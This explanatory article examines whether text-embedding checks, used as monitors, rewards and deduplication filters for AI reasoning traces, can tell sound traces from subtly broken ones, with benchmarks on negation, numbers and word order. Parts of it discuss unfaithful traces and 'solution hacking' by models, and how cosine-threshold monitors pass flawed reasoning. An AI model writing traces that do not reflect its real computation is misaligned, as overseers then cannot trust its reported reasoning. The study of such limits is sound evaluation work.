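# Can text embeddings tell sound reasoning from subtly broken reasoning?

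## Text embeddings and how they are used to check reasoning

A text embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, that a model called an encoder computes from a piece of text. Texts with related content tend to get vectors that point in similar directions, so a program can compare two passages by comparing their vectors. Search engines and recommendation systems rely on embeddings. The idea goes back to the 1950s, when linguists noticed that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain how that observation led to today's encoders in their standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*.

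AI developers also apply text embeddings to written reasoning. When a language model solves a problem step by step, the steps it writes form a reasoning trace. A monitor embeds what an AI system writes and raises an alarm when the vector is close to examples of bad output or far from examples of good output. A training reward scores a trace by its closeness to a reference trace, which the trainers take as correct, or by its distance from the model's other attempts if they want variety. Deduplication removes a trace from a training set when its vector is nearly the same as another trace's. All three uses treat closeness between vectors as a sign that the content is the same, which works only if one bad step moves the vector far enough to affect the outcome.

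### Mia's pens

A reasoning trace is sound if it uses the premises given and every step follows. Suppose Mia buys 5 packs of 12 pens and gives away 18, and the question is how many she has left. A sound trace is "5 × 12 = 60, then 60 − 18 = 42". Here are four ways to break it.

| Version | Trace | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Negated premise | "Mia does not give away 18 pens. 5 × 12 = 60, then 60 − 18 = 42" | If she keeps the pens, there is nothing to subtract |
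| Changed number | "5 × 12 = 60, then 60 − 16 = 44" | The arithmetic holds, but Mia gave away 18 |
| Swapped terms | "5 × 12 = 60, then 18 − 60 = 42" | 18 − 60 is −42 |
| Cancelling errors | "5 × 12 = 50, then 50 − 18 = 42" | 5 × 12 is 60, and 50 − 18 is 32 |

A program that checks only the final answer catches the changed number and passes everything else in the table. The swapped trace has exactly the same numbers and symbols as the sound one. A reworded solution, "Five dozen pens make sixty. Take away ten, then eight more, and forty-two remain," is also sound, but it looks much less like the original than any of the broken versions do. A check on reasoning has to rate it above the broken versions. However, in a small test with statements about a heat engine, *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (2026) found the embeddings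 of correct statements next to those of similarly worded flawed ones.

### From text to one vector

An encoder first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and symbols, and gives each token a vector. In older systems such as word2vec, from 2013, the vector is static, so "18" has the same numbers wherever it appears. The static vectors of "60 − 18 = 42" and "18 − 60 = 42" therefore have the same average, because order does not affect an average. Such an average does preserve topic. Freyaldenhoven (2026), in *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?*, proved that if documents are mixtures of topics and word order plays no part, averaged word vectors determine the mixture. Knowing the mixture is useful for sorting cities by their economies, as Freyaldenhoven did with embeddings, but it does not help distinguish between five traces that are all about pens.

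Current encoders use contextual vectors instead. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, recomputes each token's vector from the vectors of other tokens in the text, layer after layer, so the vector for "18" can differ according to which side of the minus sign it stands on. The encoder then has as many vectors as tokens and must reduce them to one, a step known as pooling. Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini Embedding 2*, describe the whole route for a recent Google encoder: the transformer produces one vector per token, mean pooling averages them, and a final linear map turns the average into 3,072 numbers. For token vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the average is

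$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j .$$

*Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead pools by appending an end-of-text marker and keeping only the marker's vector. Each token's vector in this model draws only on the tokens before it, so only the marker's vector draws on the whole text.

Averaging token vectors can make a small error hard to detect in a long trace. If one token's vector changes, the mean changes by that amount divided by n, the number of tokens. That is a twentieth of the change in a 20-token trace and a two-thousandth in a 2,000-token one. The altered token also shifts the contextual vectors of its neighbours, so the total effect can be larger, but averaging does not give extra weight to the place where the argument went wrong.

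Sentence vectors also have a more general limit. *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?* (Emerson, 2020) points out that the number of sentences with distinct meanings grows exponentially with sentence length, while the vector keeps the same number of dimensions. Keeping all those meanings apart would take either vectors of exponentially larger magnitude or extremely fine precision in each number. Without either, a sentence vector is lossy compression. This argument is about what happens as texts grow, so it doesn't settle whether a two-step sum fits into 3,072 numbers, though there seems to be plenty of room.

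*Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) measures how much averaging loses in practice. It scores pairs of texts from 0 to 1, with a high score when their token vectors have nearly the same mean but are spread out differently. Over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, the score averaged 0.396 for BERT, a language model from 2018, and 0.018 for GTE-base, an encoder made by training BERT further. Seven of the eight encoders tested scored lower than the models they started from. These results are reassuring for unrelated texts, which random Wikipedia texts mostly are. They are little evidence about near-copies, because the score is low by construction whenever two texts have similar means and similar spreads. A trace and its copy with one wrong sign would probably have both.

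### What contrastive training keeps and discards

The further training matters because pooling alone does not make a good encoder. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) argues that vectors pooled from a language model inherit a space fitted to predicting the next token, a task that does not directly train the model to represent sentence similarity. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) found a similar problem with BERT in *Sentence-BERT*. Averaging BERT's outputs matched human similarity ratings less well than averaging static word vectors, with a mean rank correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.61. Training BERT on sentence pairs raised the correlation to 0.75.

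The usual method today is contrastive training. The trainers collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and adjust the encoder so that partners move closer and other texts move away. *SimCSE* (2021), an early application to sentences, names two properties to aim for: partners should lie close together, and random texts should scatter evenly over the space. For a query q with its partner p⁺ and other texts p₁, p₂ and so on, a typical loss (the quantity that training drives down) is

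$$-\log \frac{e^{s(q,p^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,p^+)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s(q,p_j)/\tau}}$$

where s is the similarity of two vectors and τ, the temperature, is a small number that sharpens the contrast. Say τ is 0.1 and the partner scores 0.80. With a single competitor at 0.30 the loss is about 0.007, and there is almost nothing left to gain by pushing that competitor further off. With a competitor at 0.79 the loss is about 0.64. Lookalikes drive the learning.

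The information an encoder records therefore depends on which texts the trainers contrast. *Contrastive Representation Learning* (2020), a review of the method, describes the outcome as invariance to irrelevant differences within a pair and sensitivity to whatever separates the pair from the rest. A question and its answer differ in phrasing and length, so training pushes the encoder to ignore those differences. They share a topic that most other texts in the batch don't, so the encoder keeps information about topic. It also tends to keep information about shared vocabulary, which is an easy clue to topic. But a random batch will hardly ever contain the same solution with the terms of a subtraction swapped, so recording their order would barely reduce the loss.

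Trainers also use hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the right partner without being one. They often find these by running another retrieval model over the collection, but some of the results may be correct answers that nobody labelled. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), about an encoder that finds page images, describes one precaution, which is to keep only candidates that score below 95% of the true partner's similarity. If the partner scores 0.80, the cutoff is 0.76, so a copy of the partner with one wrong number, which might score 0.79, is dropped from the training data. The precaution would therefore remove the examples that teach an encoder to notice small errors. Zhang and colleagues use a more lenient loss, which ignores a supposed negative only if it scores more than 0.1 above the partner, and *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) adopts their formulation. The flawed copy would stay in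 under this rule, but someone has to add such copies to the data first.

Some encoders have been trained on contradictions, which are one kind of small difference. Reimers and Gurevych used about a million sentence pairs labeled "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". A small classifier had to predict each pair's label from the two sentence vectors and the differences between their entries. This training favors vectors that record a "not". But the vectors of contradictory sentences can still be nearly parallel, because the classifier can find the label from just a few entries.

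### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of how close two vectors lie is the cosine of the angle between them. Multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths:

$$\cos(v,w) = \frac{\sum_i v_i w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with counts of how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near other words in a corpus. The counts are 442, 8 and 2 for "cherry", 5, 1,683 and 1,670 for "digital", and 5, 3,982 and 3,325 for "information". Multiplying the matching counts for "cherry" and "information" and adding the products gives 40,716. Dividing that by the lengths of the two vectors, about 442 and 5,188, gives a cosine of 0.018. The cosine for "digital" and "information"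 is 0.996, even though "information" has about twice the counts for "data" and "computer", because dividing by the lengths leaves only direction.

The same formula reduces an encoder's 3,072 numbers to a single score. A high score can therefore have several causes, and Heldring and Torres (2026), in *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis*, complain that such scores mix similarity of argument with similarity in other features of language.

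### Why anyone puts up with this

Embeddings are attractive because they need less computation than the alternative, a cross-encoder, which reads two texts together and scores the pair. The one Zhang and colleagues released alongside their embeddings bases its score on how likely the next word is to be "yes" or "no". A cross-encoder can compare the 18 in one trace directly with the 16 in another, but it needs a separate run for every pair, and n texts form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Embedding the texts takes n runs, after which they can be compared with simple arithmetic.

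Reimers and Gurevych reported that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences took 49,995,000 runs of BERT, or about 65 hours on one graphics processor. Embedding the sentences took about 5 seconds, and computing the cosines took about 0.01 seconds. At those rates, a million sentences would take about 74 years with the cross-encoder and about ten minutes with embeddings, including the comparisons. Hardware is much faster than it was in 2019, but comparing every pair among n sentences still takes n(n − 1)/2 runs of a cross-encoder, while embedding them takes n runs.

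They also compared the embeddings with the cross-encoder on a set of debate arguments that count as similar only if they share both claim and reasoning. The embeddings nearly matched the cross-encoder on topics covered in training, but their correlation was about 7 points lower than the cross-encoder's on new topics.

The strength of this argument depends on how the embeddings are used. Deduplication compares every item with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of items. A monitor that judges each trace on its own, or a reward that compares each attempt with one reference, would need only n calls to a language model judge for n items, the same number as with an encoder. Embeddings may still be cheaper per call because an encoder can be much smaller than a capable judge and writes no text, but that advantage shrinks as language models get cheaper.

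### From a score to a decision

To act on a cosine, a monitor or filter needs a threshold, the fixed similarity score at which its decision changes. Zhang and colleagues used one to select their training data. They sampled at random from about 150 million synthetic text pairs, kept those with a cosine above 0.7, and ended with about 12 million. Encoders spread their scores differently, so a threshold that suits one encoder may accept nearly every pair scored by another.

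Two measures of how well a check performs are common in this field. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means the score tends to rank negative cases above positive ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that the check gets right. Unlike AUROC, it depends on the threshold used to separate positive from negative cases.

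Suppose, with invented scores, that two sound solutions to the pens problem have cosines of 0.96 and 0.88 with a reference trace, and two broken ones have 0.98 and 0.85. The sound solution scores higher in two of the four sound-broken pairs, so the AUROC is 0.5 with sound as the positive class. A threshold of 0.90 accepts one sound and one broken solution, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.87 accepts both sound solutions and still rejects one of the broken ones. This raises balanced accuracy to 0.75, but the ranking is unchanged, so the AUROC stays at 0.5.

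Plain accuracy is an even worse guide when errors are rare. If 95 of 100 traces are sound, a check that accepts all of them is 95% accurate but catches no errors. Its balanced accuracy is 50%.

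## What makes a reasoning trace sound

Soundness combines two requirements, groundedness and validity, which *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) treats separately. A step is grounded if it agrees with the question, and valid if its inference contains no error. Taking away 16 of Mia's pens instead of 18 breaks only groundedness, because 60 − 16 is 44. Writing 18 − 60 = 42 breaks only validity, because both numbers belong to the problem. Lee and Hockenmaier also list coherence, which requires earlier steps to supply what a step relies on. With no earlier step to explain the 60, the line "60 − 18 = 42" is incoherent, but it is still sound because the 60 follows from the question.

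*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) recommends testing validity mechanically where possible, for example by recomputing the arithmetic or running a proof checker. Most written reasoning isn't in a form that a program can check this way, so people rely instead on signs that are easier to observe.

### A correct answer

Three of the four broken traces for the pens question end in the right answer, 42, so a right answer doesn't prove that a trace is sound. If a question has only one right answer and the answer key is correct, a trace that ends in a different answer must contain a failed step. But Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and judged 16 of the reference answers faulty.

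They then collected 237 solutions to 79 of these questions from three frontier models, and had physicists and language models locate the first false step in each. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step. Most of these errors did little harm. Eight were in a line of thought that the model repaired or abandoned, seven were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips too small to change the answer. Only two solutions depended on the false step. One of these was for a problem that involved counting the eigenvalues of a certain kind below 14. The solution included a faulty argument that two of them were identical. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was still correct.

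Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) report higher rates in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. Across eleven models, between 8.2% and 44.1% of correct answers came from what they call solution hacking, in which search or guesswork replaces the derivation that the problem was meant to test. But a hacked solution can be sound, so these figures are not rates of unsoundness. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It took the sixth root, tested nearby numbers for primality and multiplied candidates until one set matched. The match proves the answer because a number has only one prime factorisation. The figures probably understate hacking, since the panel of language models that flagged the solutions missed 39% of the hacks that experts had confirmed.

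### Fluency, resemblance and faithfulness

How smoothly a reasoning trace reads is a poor guide to whether it is sound. "5 × 12 = 60, then 18 − 60 = 42" reads as smoothly as the sound version, but it reverses the subtraction. "Pens 60 cos 5 lots 12, minus 18, 42" is clumsy, yet its reasoning is sound. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) recounts a test in which AI systems answered mathematicians' own research questions with long, well-typeset proofs that were wrong in substance. Polish is poor evidence that a proof works, and it can also mislead automated graders. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that a grader built on a language model sometimes gave too much credit to elaborate proofs whose central claim was false.

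Resemblance to a reference trace doesn't reliably show whether a trace is sound. The broken pens traces are nearly copies of the sound one. A solver could also reason that 18 pens are one full pack plus six pens from another, which leaves three full packs and six loose pens, or 42. This solution is sound, though it shares few steps with the reference and the number 60 never appears in it. Nwadike and colleagues note that most reasoning problems have many solution paths, and Ren and colleagues explicitly don't count a departure from the reference solution as a fault.

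A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A model that had memorised the pens puzzle might retrieve 42 and then write a sound trace that played no part in producing it, so the trace would be unfaithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls this a direct shortcut from the prompt to the answer. A trace can also be faithful but unsound, as when a model computes 5 × 12 as 50 and 50 − 18 as 42, and writes down both steps. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that many papers instead use "faithful" to mean consistent with the question and the earlier steps, which is close to soundness.

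Nwadike and colleagues suggest testing faithfulness, in the sense used here, by changing a step and checking whether the answer changes. If the 60 in Mia's trace is replaced with 70, a model that relies on the trace should answer 52. If it still answers 42, that number didn't come from the trace. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) observes that a consistent chain of steps looks the same whether the model used it or made it up afterwards, so reading the trace can't replace this experiment. An encoder receives only text, so an embedding can't settle whether a trace is faithful. Soundness depends only on the problem and the trace, so an embedding of both could in principle record it. The encoder would need the problem because a changed number may be wrong only by comparison with the question.

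### Checking every step by program

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, measured how often correct answers come with broken traces in a setting where a program can check each step. They used iGSM, a generator of artificial grade-school word problems that keeps a record of which quantities each quantity depends on. In their running example, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut). The number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in each marsh. The question is how many organs a salt marsh contains. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23. The reference trace gives each quantity a letter:

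| Quantity | Step |
|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | w = 18 |
| Manatees per marsh | A = 3 + w = 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | Q = A = 21 |
| Organs per manatee | m = Q + w = 16 |
| Organs per marsh | z = A × m = 14 |

The checker verifies that the trace defines every name before using it, that each step uses exactly the inputs the problem prescribes, that the arithmetic is right, and that the last step defines the quantity asked for. Suppose the fourth step read m = A + w instead of m = Q + w. A and Q are both 21, so every number in the trace, including the answer, stays the same. The one-letter change still breaks the trace because the step now adds manatees to ilea, which are not the inputs the problem prescribes.

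The researchers trained small language models from scratch, only on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations. They then tested the models on 4,096 problems at each of several depths, some of them beyond the training range.

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 4,047 | 3,410 | 2,376 |
| Correct answers with an invalid trace | 20 | 256 | 750 |
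| Share of correct answers | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |
| Invalid traces with a fault visible only against the problem | 19 | 200 | 384 |

At 23 operations, 384 of the 750 invalid traces were well formed and arithmetically correct. In almost all of these, a step used the wrong quantity. The final answer was usually still right because the mistaken step happened to give the right value, or because a later multiplication by zero removed the difference. Both are common when there are only 23 possible values, so the percentages would probably be lower with ordinary numbers. The models are also tiny, and the researchers warn against extrapolating directly to frontier systems. Still, the share at 23 operations stayed at about 29% after training for twice as long, so the gap wasn't just a result of stopping training too early.

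The checker checks which quantities a step combines but not which operation combines them, so it would accept "60 + 18 = 78" for Mia's pens. At 23 operations, 109 traces passed every check but still ended in a wrong answer, so the 31.6% is, if anything, a slight undercount.

### Training on the wrong traces

A model can also learn to give correct answers from traces that make no sense for the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces were logs from A*, a standard search algorithm, and a program could replay each log to check it. One model learned from mazes with their own logs, and another from the same mazes and correct paths but with each log taken from a different maze.

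On new mazes of the kind used in training, the model with the right logs found a correct path 79.9% of the time. The model with swapped logs found one 83.3% of the time, though none of its traces was valid. A model trained without logs found one 10.0% of the time. The researchers also trained another pair of models on a different kind of maze and then applied reinforcement learning. The accuracy of the model with the right logs rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

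Swapping traces between problems did more harm in arithmetic than in mazes. Puduppully and colleagues' model still solved 82% of word problems within the training range, but mostly the short ones. At 15 operations it got 20% right, compared with 25% for a model trained without traces. Scrambling the words in the first 10% of each trace's sentences did less damage. The model then did as well as one trained on clean traces, even at 23 operations, although none of its traces passed the checker. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, it still got 75% right at 15 operations. One possible explanation, according to the researchers, is that longer word problems need more sequential computation, while new kinds of maze change only the layout. Whatever the reason, a trace can help a model find the answer without being a valid derivation of it.

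Developers building a check on reasoning need examples of sound and broken traces, and the final answer is the easiest way to label them. But if they collected "sound" examples at 23 operations by keeping every trace with a correct answer, nearly a third of the collection would be broken. Final-answer labels are also unreliable for testing a check. On the physics solutions from Yeadon and colleagues, a program that only compares final answers reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.888, yet it misses all 24 solutions with a correct answer and a false step.

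The final answer is an even cruder label for individual steps. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions by a small model and found that 18.2% of the steps in solutions with a correct answer were wrong, while 49.9% of the steps in solutions with a wrong answer were right. A reward based only on the answer treats all steps in a solution the same. Better labels are possible but take more work, such as writing a rubric for each problem. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) scored solutions against such rubrics, which cut unsupported leaps to the right answer by 71%.

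### The argument against relying on closeness

The case against using embeddings to check reasoning has three premises:

1. Soundness depends on relations between steps, and one small edit can break such a relation.
2. Encoders place texts with shared topic and wording close together.
3. The check uses only closeness.

If all three hold, the check will pass many broken traces. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Let s be the vector of a reference trace, r that of a sound solution by another route, and b that of a copy of the reference with one bad step. A check with threshold t accepts the sound alternative only if cos(s, r) ≥ t. So if

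$$\cos(s,b) \ge \cos(s,r),$$

any threshold that lets in the sound alternative also lets in the broken copy. For Mia's pens, a threshold loose enough to accept the solution that counts packs would almost certainly accept 18 − 60 = 42 as well. The argument therefore needs only the order of the scores. It doesn't matter how high they are.

Real errors often involve more than a small edit. A model that misreads a question may write different steps from that point on, which gives an encoder many more differences to detect and may leave a pattern across the steps. Yeadon and colleagues avoided planting errors in their traces because an inserted flaw may not resemble the mistakes models actually make. However, the models in the grade-school study made nearly invisible errors on their own. At 23 operations, half of the invalid traces behind correct answers had a step with the wrong inputs, which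 can differ from the correct step by one letter. This result does not show how common such errors are elsewhere.

Encoders differ, and training can change them. They place texts with similar topics and wording close together largely because of which texts contrastive training compares. An encoder trained to contrast sound traces with copies containing one wrong step might learn to embed them farther apart.

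And a check doesn't have to stop at closeness. For two vectors v and w of length 1,

$$\lVert v-w\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(v,w),$$

so even at a cosine of 0.99 they lie about 0.14 apart. If errors tend to shift vectors in a consistent direction, a classifier trained on labelled examples could detect the shift where a cosine threshold would miss it. It would need trustworthy labels, though. Trained on labels taken from final answers, it might only learn to recognise wrong answers.

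## Sensitivity to negation, quantity and word order

As the pens problem showed, a small edit can break a trace by negating a premise, changing a number or swapping two terms. Researchers have tested encoders on all three kinds of edit, though mostly in ordinary sentences. They usually use minimal pairs, which are two texts that differ only in one small edit that changes the meaning, so any difference between their vectors must come from that edit.

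People often take a high cosine between a text and its edited version as proof that the encoder missed the edit. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a typical example using the SONAR encoder. Two otherwise identical versions of a long sentence about grants, one with "may be available" and the other with "may very well be available", have a cosine of 0.96. Negating one of them raises the cosine to 0.98.

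The scores are in the wrong order here, because the contradiction scored above the harmless rewording. A score of 0.98 is not a failure in itself, since a check depends on the order of the scores, not their size. Much of the disagreement about negation comes from confusing high scores with wrong rankings.

### Negation

Proofs depend on "not" more than most writing does. A proof by contradiction starts by assuming the opposite of its conclusion, and adding or removing a single "not" makes it invalid. But the word carries almost no information about a text's topic, so ordinary contrastive training does little to make an encoder represent it.

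The belief that language models handle negation badly is fairly old. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, had BERT complete sentences such as "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a", and found its word predictions clearly insensitive to the "not". Blagec, Xu and colleagues (2021) reported an early result for embeddings in *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain*, which first appeared in 2019. They compared 11 pairs of biomedical sentences that experts had rated highly similar with 13 pairs in which one sentence negated the other. All six encoders gave the negated pairs a higher average cosine than the similar pairs, by margins from under 0.01 to 0.37. Seven pairs with antonyms scored higher still.

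The researchers urged caution because the sets were small, and their encoders predate the transformer models in use today. The comparison was also uneven, because a negated sentence keeps nearly all the words of the original while a paraphrase replaces many of them. In the corpora of *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), reversed statements shared about 72% of their words with the original and faithful rewrites about 6%. An encoder could therefore rank the pairs wrongly just because its similarity scores reflect shared words.

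In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) made the comparison fairer by testing negation against a meaningless edit of the same size. They inserted one word at a random place in a sentence, either "not" or an article ("a" or "the"), or the Dutch equivalents. For each kind of edit, they then plotted the distribution of cosines with the original sentence, which they call a concept separation curve. If an encoder is sensitive to negation, the curve for "not" should lie at lower cosines than the curve for articles.

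The researchers summarise each plot by the area that the two curves share. Divide the range of cosines into narrow bands, and let $f_i$ and $g_i$ be the shares of article copies and negated copies in band $i$. The overlap is

$$\sum_i \min(f_i, g_i),$$

which is 0 if the curves are fully separate and 1 if they coincide.

| Encoder | Short Dutch skill descriptions | Short English web sentences | English web sentences of all lengths | English survey questions |
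|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroNLP, a Dutch version of BERT | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| LaBSE, trained to match translations | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| MPNet | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| TF-IDF, a weighted word count | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.45 |

Encoders differ greatly in how well they separate the two edits. GroNLP separates them almost perfectly in short Dutch phrases but hardly at all in English, which it wasn't trained for. LaBSE does best in English. The edits tend to be harder to separate in longer sentences, as expected when a single word makes up less of the text.

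The TF-IDF row makes the good results less impressive. TF-IDF counts words, giving rarer ones more weight, and doesn't model how "not" changes a sentence's meaning. Yet it beats MPNet on every corpus in the table, presumably because "not" is rarer than "the". So a low overlap shows that "not" and an article move the vector by different amounts, but not that the encoder captures the reversal in meaning. It also doesn't show which edit moved the vector further. With fastText, an older encoder, the negated Dutch phrases were closer to the originals than the phrases with an extra article were.

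Random insertion also produces many ungrammatical sentences. The survey questions may be unsuitable for testing negation because, as *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (2023) points out, negating a question doesn't change what is being asked. The MPNet result is odd because some near-copies had cosines close to −1. The researchers attributed this to sensitivity to word position, but another MPNet-based encoder did fairly well in the English test by Li and colleagues described below, so the MPNet row is weak evidence about current encoders.

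*NevIR* (2023) tests whether search models can rank two documents that are identical except for a negation. Each of two questions fits only one of the documents, and a model gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both, so guessing scores 25%. In the original tests, no single-vector encoder scored above 12%. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with newer models. Most single-vector encoders scored between 6.5% and 22.6%, and the best, GritLM-7B, scored 39%. The best cross-encoder scored 65% and a language model that ranks the documents directly scored 77%, compared with 100% for humans.

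Encoders may score below chance on NevIR simply because they are insensitive to negation, rather than because they prefer the wrong document. An encoder that ignores the negation ranks the same document first for both questions, so it gets one right and one wrong, and scores 0%. Unlike a cosine of 0.98, low NevIR scores are real ranking failures. Training on such pairs did, however, raise one encoder to about 50%.

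### Quantity

A wrong number can make a trace ungrounded or a calculation invalid, and either way the topic stays the same.

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested how well embeddings capture numbers, using a dataset called EmbedNum-1K. They started from real financial questions that contain one number and one comparison, such as "Which stocks have a P/E ratio above 200?" (the P/E ratio is a share's price divided by its earnings). A language model wrote a second version of each question with "below" instead of "above", then wrote a right and a wrong answer to each version that differ only in the number. For the original P/E question, the right answer gives the stock a P/E of 220 and the wrong one gives it 180. The encoder embeds the question and both answers, and is counted as correct if the right answer has the higher cosine similarity to the question.

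The 1,000 questions contain equal numbers of "above" and "below", so guessing scores 50%. The researchers also made 17 variants of the dataset with numbers in other forms. Across all of them, 13 encoders averaged 54%. Encoders built from large language models averaged about 56%, and smaller BERT-type encoders about 51%.

| Form of the number | Example | Average accuracy | Best encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
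| One digit after "0." | 0.8 | 61.6% | 74.2% |
| Percentage | 8% | 59.7% | 69.9% |
| One-digit integer | 8 | 55.9% | 62.5% |
| Two-digit integer | 77 | 52.5% | 55.2% |
| Three-digit integer | 719 | 50.6% | 53.9% |
| Four-digit integer | 3035 | 50.0% | 52.3% |
| Four decimal places | 8.7713 | 50.8% | 54.9% |

Accuracy falls as the number of significant digits rises. Part of the reason is likely that encoders split long numbers into several tokens, which can obscure their size. Tokenization can't be the whole explanation, though, because spelling numbers out as words helped only slightly. This is a problem for checking reasoning, because calculations often contain multi-digit numbers.

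The averages don't show that most encoders favour larger numbers. On the original dataset, the encoder gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct got 67% of the "above" questions right and 35% of the "below" questions. The right answer has the larger number in an "above" question and the smaller number in a "below" question, so this encoder chose the larger number about two-thirds of the time on both kinds of question. Eleven of the 13 encoders did better on "above" than on "below". Their vectors evidently reflect the number, since otherwise the encoders wouldn't favour either answer, but they mostly fail to capture whether the number satisfies the condition in the question.

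The words around a number also affect how well embeddings distinguish it from other numbers. With an encoder from the family that Zhang and colleagues describe, phrases like "P/E ratio > 200" and "P/E ratio > 201" had cosine similarities close to 1, while phrases like "number > 200" and "number > 201" had lower ones. The financial terms seem to leave the number little influence on the vector. But removing the context from the questions and answers raised accuracy to 57% at most, so the surrounding words explain only part of the failure.

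To pass EmbedNum-1K, an encoder has to place 220 closer than 180 to a question about ratios above 200, which takes a small inference. Comparing Mia's trace with a reference only requires detecting that 16 isn't 18. The near-chance scores on EmbedNum-1K therefore don't show that changing a number leaves the vector unchanged. But they are evidence against checking a trace by its closeness to the problem itself, since that requires the encoder to match numbers with the conditions they should meet.

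### Word order and roles

"Every prime above 2 is odd" is true, but swapping the terms gives "every odd number above 2 is prime", which is false even though it uses almost the same words. Swapping the terms of a subtraction, a division or an "if" statement can also introduce an error. But 5 × 12 and 12 × 5 are equal, so to detect these errors an encoder would have to record both the order and when it matters.

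*Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2018) tested sensitivity to word order with comparisons such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man". Swapping the woman and the man gives a contradiction made of the same words. A classifier was given two sentence vectors from InferSent, a leading encoder at the time, and predicted whether one sentence followed from the other or contradicted it. The classifier was right 50.4% of the time. A classifier given only averaged word vectors can't do better than 50%, because averaging loses the word order.

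The training data was responsible. Among the 1,000 training pairs with the most words in common, only 8.5% were contradictions, so the model could do well by treating shared words as a sign of agreement. After the researchers added 40,000 comparison pairs and retrained it, the model got over 99% of new comparisons right without losing accuracy on its original task. A single vector can evidently encode who is more cheerful than whom if the model is trained to make that distinction. Even without such training, BERT usually told role reversals apart in Ettinger's word-prediction tests, though less sharply than people do.

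The broadest recent test is the benchmark *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026). Each test starts with an English sentence and its translation. A program converts the English sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes one thing in the graph, and turns the result back into English. For example, negating one verb turns "The doctor believes the treatment works" into "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works". An encoder succeeds if it places the translation closer to the original English sentence than to the altered one, so guessing scores 0.5.

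Besides negation, the program swaps the roles of two participants, or replaces a word with its antonym or a broader term, such as "bird" for "penguin". The table shows the average accuracy of 17 encoders on three collections of translated text.

| Edit | FLORES-200 (200 languages) | WMT24++ (61 languages) | BOUQuET (275 languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Role swap | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
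| Antonym | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Broader term | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

Encoders can detect role swaps, but they get about 20 to 30% of them wrong. Some of these errors probably come more from the language than from the edit. Accuracy is much lower for languages with little training text, and an encoder that can't represent the meaning of a translation can't match it with anything. This should be less of a problem for English traces.

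The test is also easier because a parser and a generator have processed the altered sentences but not the originals. In FLORES-200, the median altered sentence has 20 tokens and the median original has 24, so some edits probably lose content. In one role swap, a sentence about tidal forces between galaxies produced the phrase "the team forcing the dark matter of the galaxy to darken". An encoder could reject that sentence without encoding who did what to whom. Scores may be lower for clean swaps, which keep the same words.

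### Why the tests disagree about negation

Averaged across encoders, negation is the easiest edit in ALEE on all three collections, despite its reputation as the hardest. On WMT24++, it leads antonyms and broader terms by only about 0.01. For LaBSE, broader terms are slightly easier than negation on all three collections.

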